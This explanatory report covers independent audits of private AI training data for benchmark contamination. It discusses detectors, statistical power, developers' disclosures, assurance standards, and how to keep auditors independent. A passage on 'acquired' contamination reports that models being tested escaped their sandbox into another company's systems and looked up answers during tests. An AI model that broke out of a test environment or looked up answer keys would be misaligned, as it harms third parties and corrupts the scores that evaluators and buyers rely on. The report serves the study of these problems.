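# Independent audits of private AI training data for benchmark contamination

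## Why outsiders ask to see private training data

In a proposed independent audit for benchmark contamination, an outside party bound by a nondisclosure agreement would search an AI model's private training data for the test questions on which its developer reports scores, then report publicly on the result. Developers publish test results for most of the models they release, and some say they kept the test questions out of the training data. The audit is meant to let outsiders check, which almost nobody outside the company can do now because the data is secret.

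### Training, testing and leaks

Developers train a large language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text, mostly from the web. During fine-tuning, it trains on much smaller collections of worked problems, conversations and judgements about which of two answers is better. "Corpus" here means the data from all these stages. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring and comparing models. MMLU, one of the most widely used, tests knowledge across many subjects with multiple-choice questions.

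A benchmark score means little if the model could simply reproduce the answers. Contamination is the presence in the training data of test items, or of material similar enough to raise the score even if the model lacks the ability being tested. This used to be a smaller worry because whoever designed a test generally fixed the training set as well. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) explain that developers now choose their own training data and often keep it private, while benchmark designers often publish their questions on the web, where developers collect text.

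One MMLU item asks what would probably happen if a firm lengthened its credit period from 30 to 60 days in response to a similar move by all its competitors. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that question on a web page in a January 2025 release of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web text commonly used for pretraining. The page had the same wording and the same four options, with the correct answer underneath. A model trained on that page could get the item right without understanding trade credit.

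Benchmark items can end up in training data without anyone cheating. Benchmark designers take questions from websites. Quizzes and later benchmarks reuse those questions, and papers and blogs print them as examples. Xu and colleagues searched several public corpora for items from 24 benchmarks, and called an item "dirty" when at least 80% of its 50-character strings appeared in the corpus. In DCLM-baseline, a public pretraining dataset, 27.7% of the sampled MMLU items were dirty. The figure for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, was 40.1%, but this is less alarming than it looks because they searched for the reading passages in benchmarks of that kind, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia. New benchmarks can also become contaminated quickly. None of the 30 problems in AIME-2024, a mathematics competition, appeared in the older corpora, but three of them were in the January 2025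 crawl.

All of this concerns public text, and a developer may have filtered the same pages out before training. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) defines this step, called decontamination, as removing evaluation data from the training dataset. How well the filter works depends on what counts as a match. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which presents a search tool that tolerates changed, added and missing words, lists 36 benchmark items that only the tolerant search had flagged. One is an MMLU question about the two most common causes of food-borne illness in the United States and Europe. The similar text in the corpus is a sentence naming certain bacteria and viruses as the most common causes there. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this is a leaked test item or a fact that any model trained on broad text should learn, and a definition of contamination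 that includes close matches covers many such cases.

Finding a benchmark in the training data also doesn't show that it raised a model's score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tested the effect of exposure with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task had four possible values, and the correct one depended on an arbitrary private fact that could not be worked out from the task. Singh trained models in pairs and gave each member the facts for a different half of the tasks, so every task had an exposed and an unexposed result. Models scored about 25%, the rate expected by chance, on tasks whose facts they had not seen. Exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language, and nearly all of the gain remained when the tasks were reworded. The experiment shows that exposure can inflate scores and that the effect can vary by a factor of three between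 settings, but its setup was artificial, so these figures can't be used as a general correction for suspicious scores.

### What a model's behaviour can reveal

The model itself is the one thing outsiders can examine, and suspicion often starts there. OpenAI reported a strong result for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and said there was no contamination. Zhang and colleagues recount that the model was later found to have solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. That contrast is hard to explain without some kind of memorisation, but it doesn't show which texts were in the corpus or at what stage they entered. Singh points out that even a word-for-word correct answer does not reveal whether general ability or prior access produced it.

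Researchers have therefore built statistical detectors, and Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, put three of the leading ones to the test. All three need the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, and they use them differently:

- LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect dataset with a reference set that certainly was not in the training data. It asks whether the model finds the suspect texts more predictable on average than the reference texts.
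- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is for cases where no such reference set exists. A second, smaller model writes artificial endings for the suspect texts, and the test is whether the audited model's probabilities help to tell real endings from artificial ones, beyond what the text alone gives away.
- CoDeC puts another example from the same dataset in front of each text. On new material the example usually improves the model's predictions, while on memorised material it tends to be useless or to get in the way. The contamination score is the share of texts on which the model's confidence fell.

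Zarzecki and colleagues ran these three detectors on 25 models whose training data is known well enough to check the results: four Pythia and three OLMo 2 models, which are from fully open families, seven medical models and eleven Polish ones. Each test applied one detector to one model and one part of a dataset, and 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct. Adding up the published tables by method gives 105 correct results out of 144 for LLM Dataset Inference, 25 of 47 for Post-Hoc Dataset Inference and 71 of 144 for CoDeC, counting inconclusive CoDeC scores as misses.

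Even those totals slightly overstate how well the detectors work, because a method can often be right by rarely flagging data. On OLMo 2, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference got 13 of 15 right, but 12 of the 13 were findings that the model had not been trained on the data. For two of the three model sizes, it missed the one training set that was in the corpus.

The failures have identifiable causes. LLM Dataset Inference works when the reference set differs from the suspect set only in whether the model was trained on it, and on the Pythia models it scored 28 of 32. Real benchmarks seldom meet that condition. Their training and test portions can differ in difficulty or style, and the method then treats that difference as evidence of training. It flagged the training portions of MMLU and of DROP, another reading benchmark, on all three OLMo 2 models, none of which had trained on them. Post-Hoc Dataset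 Inference has too little data at benchmark scale, since 2,000 documents are not enough to teach the second model to write convincing endings. With nearly the full data, its score on Pythia rose from 12 of 32 to 23 of 32. CoDeC can tell broad kinds of source apart but gives almost the same score to the training and test portions of one dataset, which a benchmark audit needs to distinguish. Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings and no model above 27 billion parameters, so careful tuning might improve the results somewhat. They conclude that statistical detection cannot yet replace transparent records of where the data came from.

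Two of the same researchers also worked on a newer method that needs less access. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) uses only output text, because commercial services reveal few or no token probabilities. The model predicts selected tokens of a document twice, once from the document's own preceding text and once with three related documents added in front. The method counts how often the added documents correct a wrong prediction or make a correct one wrong. On 11 open models, the resulting score separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The unseen texts were all newer than the training data, so differences in when the texts were written may explain part of this result.

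The method broke down on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the document, and the expected token appeared at only about 1% of positions. For Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that were very probably in the training data scored close to material from 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the recent material on any of the five models, even though many copies of it are on the web. Lau and colleagues attribute the weak signal to the models' strength, because extra context can change little when a model already predicts common text almost perfectly. If they are right, detectors of this type will get worse as models get better. The method also requires a feature that lets users write the beginning of the model's reply, which some providers have withdrawn. Lau and colleagues accept that black-box evidence, which comes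 from outputs alone, cannot prove that a developer trained on particular data.

### When "no evidence" means a weak test

When a detector finds no contamination, the benchmark may be clean, or the test may have been too weak to detect it. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) gives a way to estimate how weak a test is.

A detector assigns every benchmark item a score that tends to differ between items in the training data and clean ones. Let e be the gap between the two average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores among clean items. Let m be the number of independent items that the auditor tests. If only a share of the benchmark leaked, the average score moves by that share times e, while the random noise in the average shrinks with the square root of m. Now allow a 5% rate of false alarms and ask for an 80% chance of catching real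 contamination. The movement must then be about 2.486 times the noise, which gives

smallest detectable exposed share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

For a benchmark of 1,000 items and a detector with e = 0.2, roughly 39% of the benchmark would have to be in the corpus before the test could reliably detect the leak (2.486 / (0.2 × √1,000) ≈ 0.39). If 10% had leaked, the same approximation gives the test only about a 16% chance of detecting it. Halving the detectable share takes four times as many items.

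An e of 0.2 is plausible. Shihab and colleagues further trained a small open model on text that included SQuAD items, with four copies of each. Their best detectors reached an e of 0.74 when the items were verbatim, 0.34 when the word order was scrambled and 0.15 when the text held only the answers. In a stricter rerun, they compared each contaminated model with a twin trained on clean text and could not distinguish the effect of the answer-only leak from that of ordinary training. If exposure leaves no trace in a model's outputs, an auditor cannot detect it by testing those outputs, however many items the auditor has.

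Shihab and colleagues warn that the formula is unreliable at small samples. They used it to choose sample sizes in nine settings that had passed their validity checks, and it gave sizes between 14 and 72 items. The formula predicted a detection rate of 80%, but the actual rates ranged from 1% to 74%. On a small benchmark, the blind spot is therefore probably larger than the formula suggests, and the 39% above is only a rough guide.

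An outsider usually cannot measure e, because doing so takes items known to be in the corpus and comparable items known to be absent, and outsiders generally have neither for a closed model. They therefore do not know how strong their test is. This limit applies to inferring contamination from a model's behaviour but, as Shihab and colleagues note, not to searching the corpus directly.

### The case for a confidential audit

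Evaluators already use fresh questions to some extent. Zhang and colleagues discuss hidden test sets and newly written questions. Hidden test sets make training on the questions much less likely, but the public has to take one organisation's word that the test is sound. Newly written questions go stale as later models train on later data. The paper also discusses canary strings, unique markers that benchmark designers put in their files so that developers can filter them out, but this filter misses copies of a question that lack the marker. Public benchmarks remain the industry standard, and none of these methods helps with scores that developers have already published.

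Zhang and colleagues want developers to release the training data, or at least statistics on its overlap with the tests. Releasing the data would let anyone search it, but few developers release theirs. Statistics are easier to publish, but in 2024 only 9 of 30 models came with enough information of either kind. Published statistics are also less convincing as evidence because the developer picks the method, runs the search and reports the result.

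*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify what leading AI companies claim and judge how well the companies' work meets established standards. The auditors would get "deep, secure access" to information that the companies don't publish. Verification here means confirming whether a specific claim is true. A model evaluation measures what a system can do or how it behaves, and an outsider can often run one with only a customer's account. For example, an evaluator might report that a model answers 90% of MMLU correctly, while an auditor would check the training data to see whether the developer's statement about how it kept MMLU out is true.

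The audit also differs from public disclosure because it keeps the evidence private and releases only the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the details outsiders would need are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and they point out that companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors and prospective buyers under controlled terms. They suggest, for example, showing certain material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. Their proposal focuses on safety and security, not benchmark scores, so applying it to contamination is an extension. The extension is fairly natural because a decontamination claim is a factual statement about records the developer holds. As of December 2026, no standing system of such audits exists.

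## Turning a decontamination claim into something an auditor can check

### What developers say now

Developers who describe decontamination usually do so in a system card, the document they publish with a new model to report on its training, safety and test results. In November 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described three filters in its card for Claude Opus 4.5:

- For multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, it removed any training document that contained at least five question-and-answer pairs word for word.
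- For longer test items, it compared 20-grams, meaning runs of 20 consecutive tokens, and dropped any document with an overlap of more than 40% with an evaluation.
- It dropped documents that carried either of two widely used canary strings, sometimes along with related documents.

Staff then searched the training data by hand for pieces of the benchmarks and found low levels of contamination for many of them.

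Because Anthropic gives numbers, outsiders can work out some of what would get through. A web page with four MMLU questions and their answers would pass the exact-match filter. The 40% rule is harder to judge because Anthropic does not state in the card what the percentage is a share of. A 3,000-token web page that quotes one 200-token question in full contains all 181 of the question's 20-grams, so the overlap is 100% when measured against the question. The page has 2,981 20-grams in total, so the overlap is only about 6% when measured against the page. The rule would remove the page under the first measure and keep it under the second.

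Anthropic also admits that the filters failed in places. On one problem from AIME, the mathematics competition, Opus 4.5's working led to the fraction 27903/32768. The problem asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which would have given 60,671, but the model gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic investigated and found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers still in the corpus.

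Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) refers readers to the Opus 4.5 card for the decontamination method instead of describing one, and adds that decontamination is "not an exact science". Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on AIME 2025, and Anthropic warns that contamination may have inflated the score. Readers can't tell from the cross-reference whether Anthropic kept the same thresholds or ran the filters for benchmarks it had not used before.

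The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that Anthropic searched the pretraining data for text from CharXiv Reasoning, a test on charts from scientific papers, and found most of the question-and-answer pairs. Anthropic kept the score because the model did better on 100 items that staff had altered so that the answers changed. Anthropic also found a large fraction of the images from MMMU-Pro, a test built on illustrated exam questions, in the training data. It left that score out because it could not write enough equivalent variants to measure the effect. The Opus 4.6 card had listed 73.9% on the same benchmark two months earlier. For SWE-bench, where models repair real software, a Claude model rated how likely each solution was to be a memorised copy. At Anthropic's reference setting, this flagged 8–15% of the problems in each version of the benchmark, and excluding them cut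 Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points.

Anthropic deserves credit for these disclosures, which show that a developer can search its own corpus for a named benchmark. But Anthropic chose which benchmarks to discuss, how to search for them and which scores to keep.

Anthropic's later system cards contain less about decontamination. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, has no section on it. For SWE-bench, the card refers to the memorisation check in the Mythos Preview card, which examined solutions by other models. For mathematics, Anthropic is confident that there was no contamination, partly because the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after it had collected "almost all" of Sonnet 5's pretraining data. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reported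 91.33% on research problems taken from paper abstracts posted in June 2026. The training data may extend into that month, and Anthropic says that it had not checked for overlap and cannot rule out some contamination.

OpenAI publishes less on the subject. The passage on training data in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions filtering, including to reduce personal information, but not the removal of test items. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that EU law requires, lists filters for quality, duplicates, safety, personal information, illegal content and piracy sites, but none for benchmarks. The form has no question about benchmarks, and OpenAI entered "N/A" in the optional box for other information about data processing. OpenAI may well remove test items from its data, but neither the passage nor the form gives an auditor a claim to check.

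*Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Google has confirmed it uses other filters for benchmark data and does not filter on canary strings. It also reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the canary from BIG-bench, an early benchmark. This is unsurprising for Gemini given Google's policy, but Anthropic says it drops documents that contain this string. Claude's result doesn't prove that BIG-bench tasks were in Anthropic's corpus, because the canary also appears in blog posts about evaluation, and a copy with unusual formatting might have slipped past the filter. Someone with access to the corpus could search for the string and check whether the documents containing it include BIG-bench tasks.

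### How often documents disclose controls

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, measured how much 41 documents disclose about the capability scores they report: 12 system cards, 20 papers that introduce benchmarks and nine reports by outside evaluators. Two coders who had not helped design the study worked through the documents separately, using the same manual. For the first capability score in each document, they looked for eight pieces of information and recorded whether the document stated each one fully, mentioned it without the necessary detail or left it out.

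Of the 38 documents that remained after exclusions, two (5%) fully reported a control on direct contamination, meaning test items in the training data. Only eight (21%) mentioned such a control at all, and a bare assurance with no method counted as a mention. A document could qualify as fully reporting a control by describing a decontamination check, a canary string or a genuinely held-out test set, without giving a match rule or a threshold. These rates are a first estimate. They may be slightly unfair to system cards, which cover dozens of evaluations in limited space, and half of the 38 documents came from only seven organisations. However, the error would have to be very large for full reporting to be common practice.

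The coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, with partial credit for near misses. On the 29 documents in the main round, kappa for the eight pieces of information ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. When one coder later recoded five documents, the kappa between their old and new codes was 0.84.

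Part of the low agreement comes from the statistic itself, because kappa drops sharply when nearly every document gets the same code. A second measure that allows for this was 0.68 for direct contamination, above the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. It was only 0.50 for answers that a model picks up during the test, and much of that disagreement was over whether the category applied to a document at all. Because the study had only two coders, it can't fully establish whether they disagreed because the manual was unclear or because they read differently. Still, they were careful readers with written instructions, and they only had to decide what a document claimed. An auditor has to decide whether the claim is true, so the claim's terms need to be much more precise.

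### Five types of contamination

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types according to which remedy each one escapes. They argue that keeping a test set private prevents only the direct type. A corpus search reaches somewhat further:

| Type | What reaches the model | What a corpus search can do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item itself, in any wording | Find it, if the match rule is good enough |
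| Derivative | The source from which someone wrote the item | Find it, if the benchmark's designers list their sources |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks the model to predict | Show from document dates whether the corpus runs past the event |
| Distributional | Many items of the same pattern, but not this one | Very little |
| Acquired | The answer, which the model finds during the test | Nothing |

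Derivative contamination is common in expert fields. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genetics benchmark built from published case reports. The questions never leaked, but a model trained on the reports can recall the answers. An auditor could search the training data for the reports and would probably find them. Whether that makes the score misleading depends on what the benchmark should measure, since a test of medical knowledge can reasonably reward knowing the literature.

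Distributional contamination requires a different experiment. Models that do well on newly written word problems can fail when someone changes the names and numbers. A developer, or an outsider without access to the corpus, can test for this by comparing scores on original and altered items, much as Anthropic did with CharXiv.

Answers that a model acquires during a test also leave no trace in the training data. A model may find the fix for a software bug in the project's version history, look up the benchmark on the web or, in the extreme case, break out of the test environment. In July 2026, models being tested on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and got into another company's systems, although accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key. The evidence is in the logs of the particular test run, so a search of the training corpus can find nothing even when the model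 got its score by looking up the answers.

Angulo and colleagues point out that whoever runs a test can check for distributional and acquired contamination without help, but checking for the other three types often requires access to the corpus or a verified cutoff date, which only the developer has. A confidential audit would be most useful for those three types.

### What auditors need from a claim

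Accountants already give opinions on many things besides financial statements, such as a company's water use or data security. In the United States, they follow the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The main international standard is ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Under both, the auditor compares the subject matter with stated criteria.

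An assertion is the responsible party's declaration that the subject matter meets the criteria. An auditor can check an assertion such as "Our factories used two million cubic metres of water in 2025, measured at the mains", but not one as vague as "We are careful with water". "We decontaminated our training data" is also too vague, because a developer could say it truthfully after running one weak filter on one part of the corpus.

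Criteria are the rules for measuring, and both standards require them to be relevant, complete, unbiased and precise enough for different practitioners to reach similar results. The low kappas suggest that contamination criteria may not meet the last requirement. Separate bodies write the accounting rules that companies must follow, but there are no generally accepted rules for measuring contamination. ISAE 3000 allows criteria written for a single engagement, provided that they are suitable and the report's readers can see them. A developer that picks its own match rule can pick one that finds very little, so the rule has to be public even if the data stays secret.

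### The claim rewritten

Imagine a developer called Arbor that releases a model, Arbor 2.0. Its pretraining corpus has 10 billion documents and 15 trillion tokens, and its fine-tuning corpus has 5 million examples. Arbor reports that the model scores 82% on FieldTest 1.1, a benchmark of 1,000 questions of about 200 tokens each. One complete copy of FieldTest would make up about one 75-millionth of the pretraining tokens. Arbor's system card states that the company decontaminated its training data. A version that an auditor could check might read:

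> The data used to train the version of Arbor 2.0 released on 1 September 2026 contained matches for at most 10 of the 1,000 questions in FieldTest 1.1, as measured on 1 October 2026. This claim covers pretraining and every stage of fine-tuning. A question has a match if any single document or fine-tuning example contains at least half of the question's 20-grams, ignoring capitals, punctuation and formatting.

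Each detail closes a gap found in real documents. A claim needs to name the model version because developers keep updating their models. For example, OpenAI's training-data summary applies to GPT-6 Astra and all later releases in its lifecycle, but a later release could be trained on data that nobody had searched.

Naming the training stages in the claim stops a developer from searching only the web pages. OpenAI's summary also lists tasks written by professionals, users' conversations and synthetic text from three earlier GPT models. Test questions could enter the training data through any of these sources. For example, a user might paste a question into a chat, or an older model might reproduce one it had memorised in the synthetic text used to train a newer model.

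The benchmark version matters because some training on benchmark material is legitimate. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 on the public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, and the organisation behind the benchmark then scored the model on private ones. An auditor who searched for the public puzzles would find many matches, but they would be little help in judging the score.

Arbor's match rule specifies a share of the question's 20-grams, which avoids the ambiguity in the 40% rule. The rule may still miss reworded copies, which the assertion doesn't cover. The dates identify the model and measurement the claim refers to. Arbor needs a new assertion if it later changes the data or if the benchmark's designers issue version 1.2.

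The threshold of 10 questions is a judgement about materiality. Under ISAE 3000, an error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the people who rely on the information. Suppose the nearest rival to Arbor 2.0 scores 81%, which is 10 questions behind. If 10 questions leaked and Arbor 2.0 would otherwise have got all of them wrong, its clean score would also be 81%. With a threshold of 10, matched questions could at most have turned a tie into a lead.

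That is a cautious choice. If the leaked questions were of ordinary difficulty, a model that scores around 82% would have answered about eight of the ten correctly anyway, so the leak would have added only about 0.2 points. Roughly 55 such questions would be needed to add a full point. A one-point lead is also weak evidence, because the standard error of an 82% score on 1,000 questions is about 1.2 points. A buyer who only needs a model that scores at least 75% could accept up to 70 leaked questions even on the worst assumption. The auditor therefore has to know who will use the report before setting a threshold.

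### How much confidence to buy

The same assertion can lead to three kinds of engagement, which differ in how much work the auditor does and what readers may conclude.

In a reasonable assurance engagement, which the AICPA calls an examination, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The auditor then gives a positive opinion, for instance that Arbor's assertion is fairly stated. Besides running the search, the auditor would need evidence that the search tool works and that Arbor handed over the entire corpus.

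A limited assurance engagement, or review, involves less work and leaves a higher risk of error. The auditor might interview Arbor's engineers, read the filter's logs and rerun it on part of the data. The conclusion is worded negatively, stating that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the assertion is materially wrong. ISAE 3000 allows the amount of work to vary widely, from just enough to be meaningful to just short of reasonable assurance. Readers can therefore learn little from the label alone and have to read the summary of the work that the report must include.

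In agreed-upon procedures, the auditor carries out a list of steps and reports the findings without an opinion. This work has its own international standard, separate from ISAE 3000, but the AICPA includes it among its attestation standards. The auditor could run the match rule over the files Arbor supplies and list every question with a match. The report might show matches for 14 of the 1,000 questions, and readers would decide whether 14 is too many. Since 2019, the AICPA's standard has allowed auditors to write such reports for general use, so Arbor could publish one.

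Agreed-upon procedures are probably the most realistic way to start. They don't require consensus on how much contamination is too much, or require the auditor to vouch for things nobody yet knows how to verify. But a good result is easy to misread. If the auditor reports no matches, many people will conclude that the model wasn't trained on the test, even though the auditor gave no opinion on whether the files searched were the whole corpus.

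## Choosing an independent auditor and deciding who pays

Readers of a contamination report cannot repeat the search, because they will never see the data. If the auditor skips part of the work or plays down a finding, people outside the developer will probably never know. They have to trust the auditor, yet in most audits the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor.

### Threats to independence

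Financial auditors have the same problem. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the US energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for other work. Congress responded to the collapse with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Together with the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, the Act covers most of the ways an auditor can come to depend on a listed company.

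An auditor whose fee depends on the result has a reason to bias it, and the SEC bans such fees. A fixed fee can also be a problem when one client provides much of the auditor's income. Brundage and colleagues report that other fields typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but they suspect that AI may need a higher one because there are so few leading developers. For example, a firm whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get 16.7% of its income from each, which exceeds both limits. It would need at least 11 such clients to bring each below 10%.

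Even on a fixed fee, an auditor may go easy on a client in the hope of next year's contract. Under Sarbanes–Oxley, a committee of independent directors, not the managers who prepared the accounts, hires, pays and oversees the auditor. A listed company that changes its auditor must announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the old one, which makes it harder to shop quietly for a friendlier opinion. The lead partner on an audit must step down after five years, but the company can keep the same firm indefinitely. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of mandatory rotation of audit firms, which Congress did not adopt.

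AI developers negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each evaluator, and sometimes the public never learns who the evaluator was. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, partly to stop developers from seeking out lenient auditors.

Owning shares in the client is a more direct conflict of interest. The SEC bars an audit firm and the staff on the audit from holding any direct investment in the client. Brundage and colleagues would relax this rule for AI because many people with the right expertise hold shares in developers, and former employees of private companies often can't sell theirs quickly. Under their proposal, the lead auditor could hold no direct stake, but other team members could keep their shares if they disclosed them. This leaves a gap in a contamination audit, because the person who writes the search code can influence the result as much as the lead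 auditor can.

An auditor that also consults for a client has more income to lose and may end up auditing its own work. Sarbanes–Oxley bans auditors from selling bookkeeping, financial computer system design and certain other services to the companies they audit. The company's audit committee must approve most other services in advance. A similar conflict would arise with training data if a firm designed the decontamination filter for Arbor, the imaginary developer, and then audited Arbor's claim about it.

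Staff who move between auditor and client may remain loyal to their former employer. Under Sarbanes–Oxley, a firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. SEC rules also bar people who move from the client to the auditor from auditing any period in which they worked for the client. By that standard, a former Arbor engineer could not audit a corpus that Arbor put together while the engineer worked there.

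Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. Because experts are scarce, however, they would let a developer's recent employees join an audit as subcontractors with narrow technical tasks. They admit that a lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. One remedy they suggest is making lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

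Dependence on continued access is a bigger problem in AI than in finance. A listed company must file audited accounts, so it cannot do without an auditor, and Sarbanes–Oxley makes it illegal for the company's officers to coerce or mislead the auditor in order to distort the accounts. AI developers mostly take part in evaluations voluntarily, and evaluators may avoid unwelcome findings because they need the developer's cooperation to see its next model. Losing that access could hurt a research group more than losing the fee. A developer could reduce the pressure by committing to several years of audits in advance, but it would return as the contract neared its end.

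The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under SEC supervision, to oversee auditors. The board registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects samples of their work and can fine or ban them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years. A levy, mostly on listed companies, pays for the board, but each company still pays its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI. In an opinion piece (*Schellman CEO*, 2026), Desai, who heads a firm that sells AI assessments, also asks who audits the AI auditors.

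### The Gujarat experiment

Under these rules, the client still pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting plants there to have outside auditors measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that auditors often skipped measurements.

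The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, each plant had to use a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

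Near the end, the researchers also had the colleges back-check a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-check readings were over it. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties.

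The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise that step separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. Some false reporting also continued. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. The results still persuaded the regulator. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015.

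The finding most relevant to AI is that the same auditors were more truthful when the client neither chose nor paid them. There is no obvious reason this would apply only to pollution. Back-checks might even work better on training data, because emissions change from day to day, while searching the same files with the same match rule should always produce the same result.

Suppose Arbor's auditor left 20 matched questions out of its report on FieldTest, the 1,000-question benchmark. A second team that reran the search for a random 200 questions would have about a 99% chance of catching at least one omission. With ten omissions, the chance would be about 89%. This check would expose a careless or dishonest auditor, but not a developer that withheld files from both teams.

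Other conditions in Gujarat don't exist in AI. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity for failing to file an audit, yet roughly 30% of the plants filed none in a given year. An AI developer can usually decline a contamination audit. The researchers had 42 audit firms in the first year. Only a handful of organisations could search a private corpus, and some of those would have conflicts of interest with particular developers.

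Auditors would also need time to learn each developer's data systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in fields that require this kind of preparation. The money for the experiment's central fund was raised for the study, so the experiment doesn't show how auditors behave when the industry they audit pays into the fund.

### Other ways to pay

A modest reform is to pay in advance. Duflo and colleagues recount that in 2008, credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to require payment up front for their ratings. Arbor could likewise deposit the whole fee with a third party before the search began. The auditor would then have no reason to worry about losing this year's fee, but could still hope to be hired again next year.

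Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the audited company: insurers, a regulator-run fund, business customers in high-stakes fields, or a levy on the industry. They don't recommend any of these because there is little evidence on how well they work. They think insurers deserve particular attention, since insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. That argument is weaker for benchmark contamination, because an inflated maths score will seldom lead to an insurance claim. Customers who choose models by their scores have a stronger interest than insurers, but each would prefer that someone else paid for a public report, a problem that a levy avoids.

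Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, with the first contribution from the Frontier Model Forum. A pooled fund would stop an auditor from depending on one client. However, the Forum is the developers' industry body, so auditors could still depend on the industry unless someone outside it assigned the work.

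A fixed fee would also prevent the price competition seen in Gujarat. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor similarly argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from rivals who undercut them. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Instead, six companies have each agreed to hire an external safety auditor by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Their accord names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026).

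### Audited benchmarks in computing

The computer industry has had audited benchmark results for decades. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), a consortium founded in 1988, publishes benchmarks for the speed and cost of database systems. For TPC-C, one of these benchmarks, the vendor runs the test itself and hires a TPC-certified auditor. The auditor must not gain anything from the outcome beyond the audit fee, and must not have been a paid performance consultant on the same run. The auditor checks the run against the specification, including whether the database keeps completed transactions after a failure, and signs a letter of attestation. The vendor publishes the letter with a full report on the hardware, software and prices, and rivals have 60 days to challenge the result.

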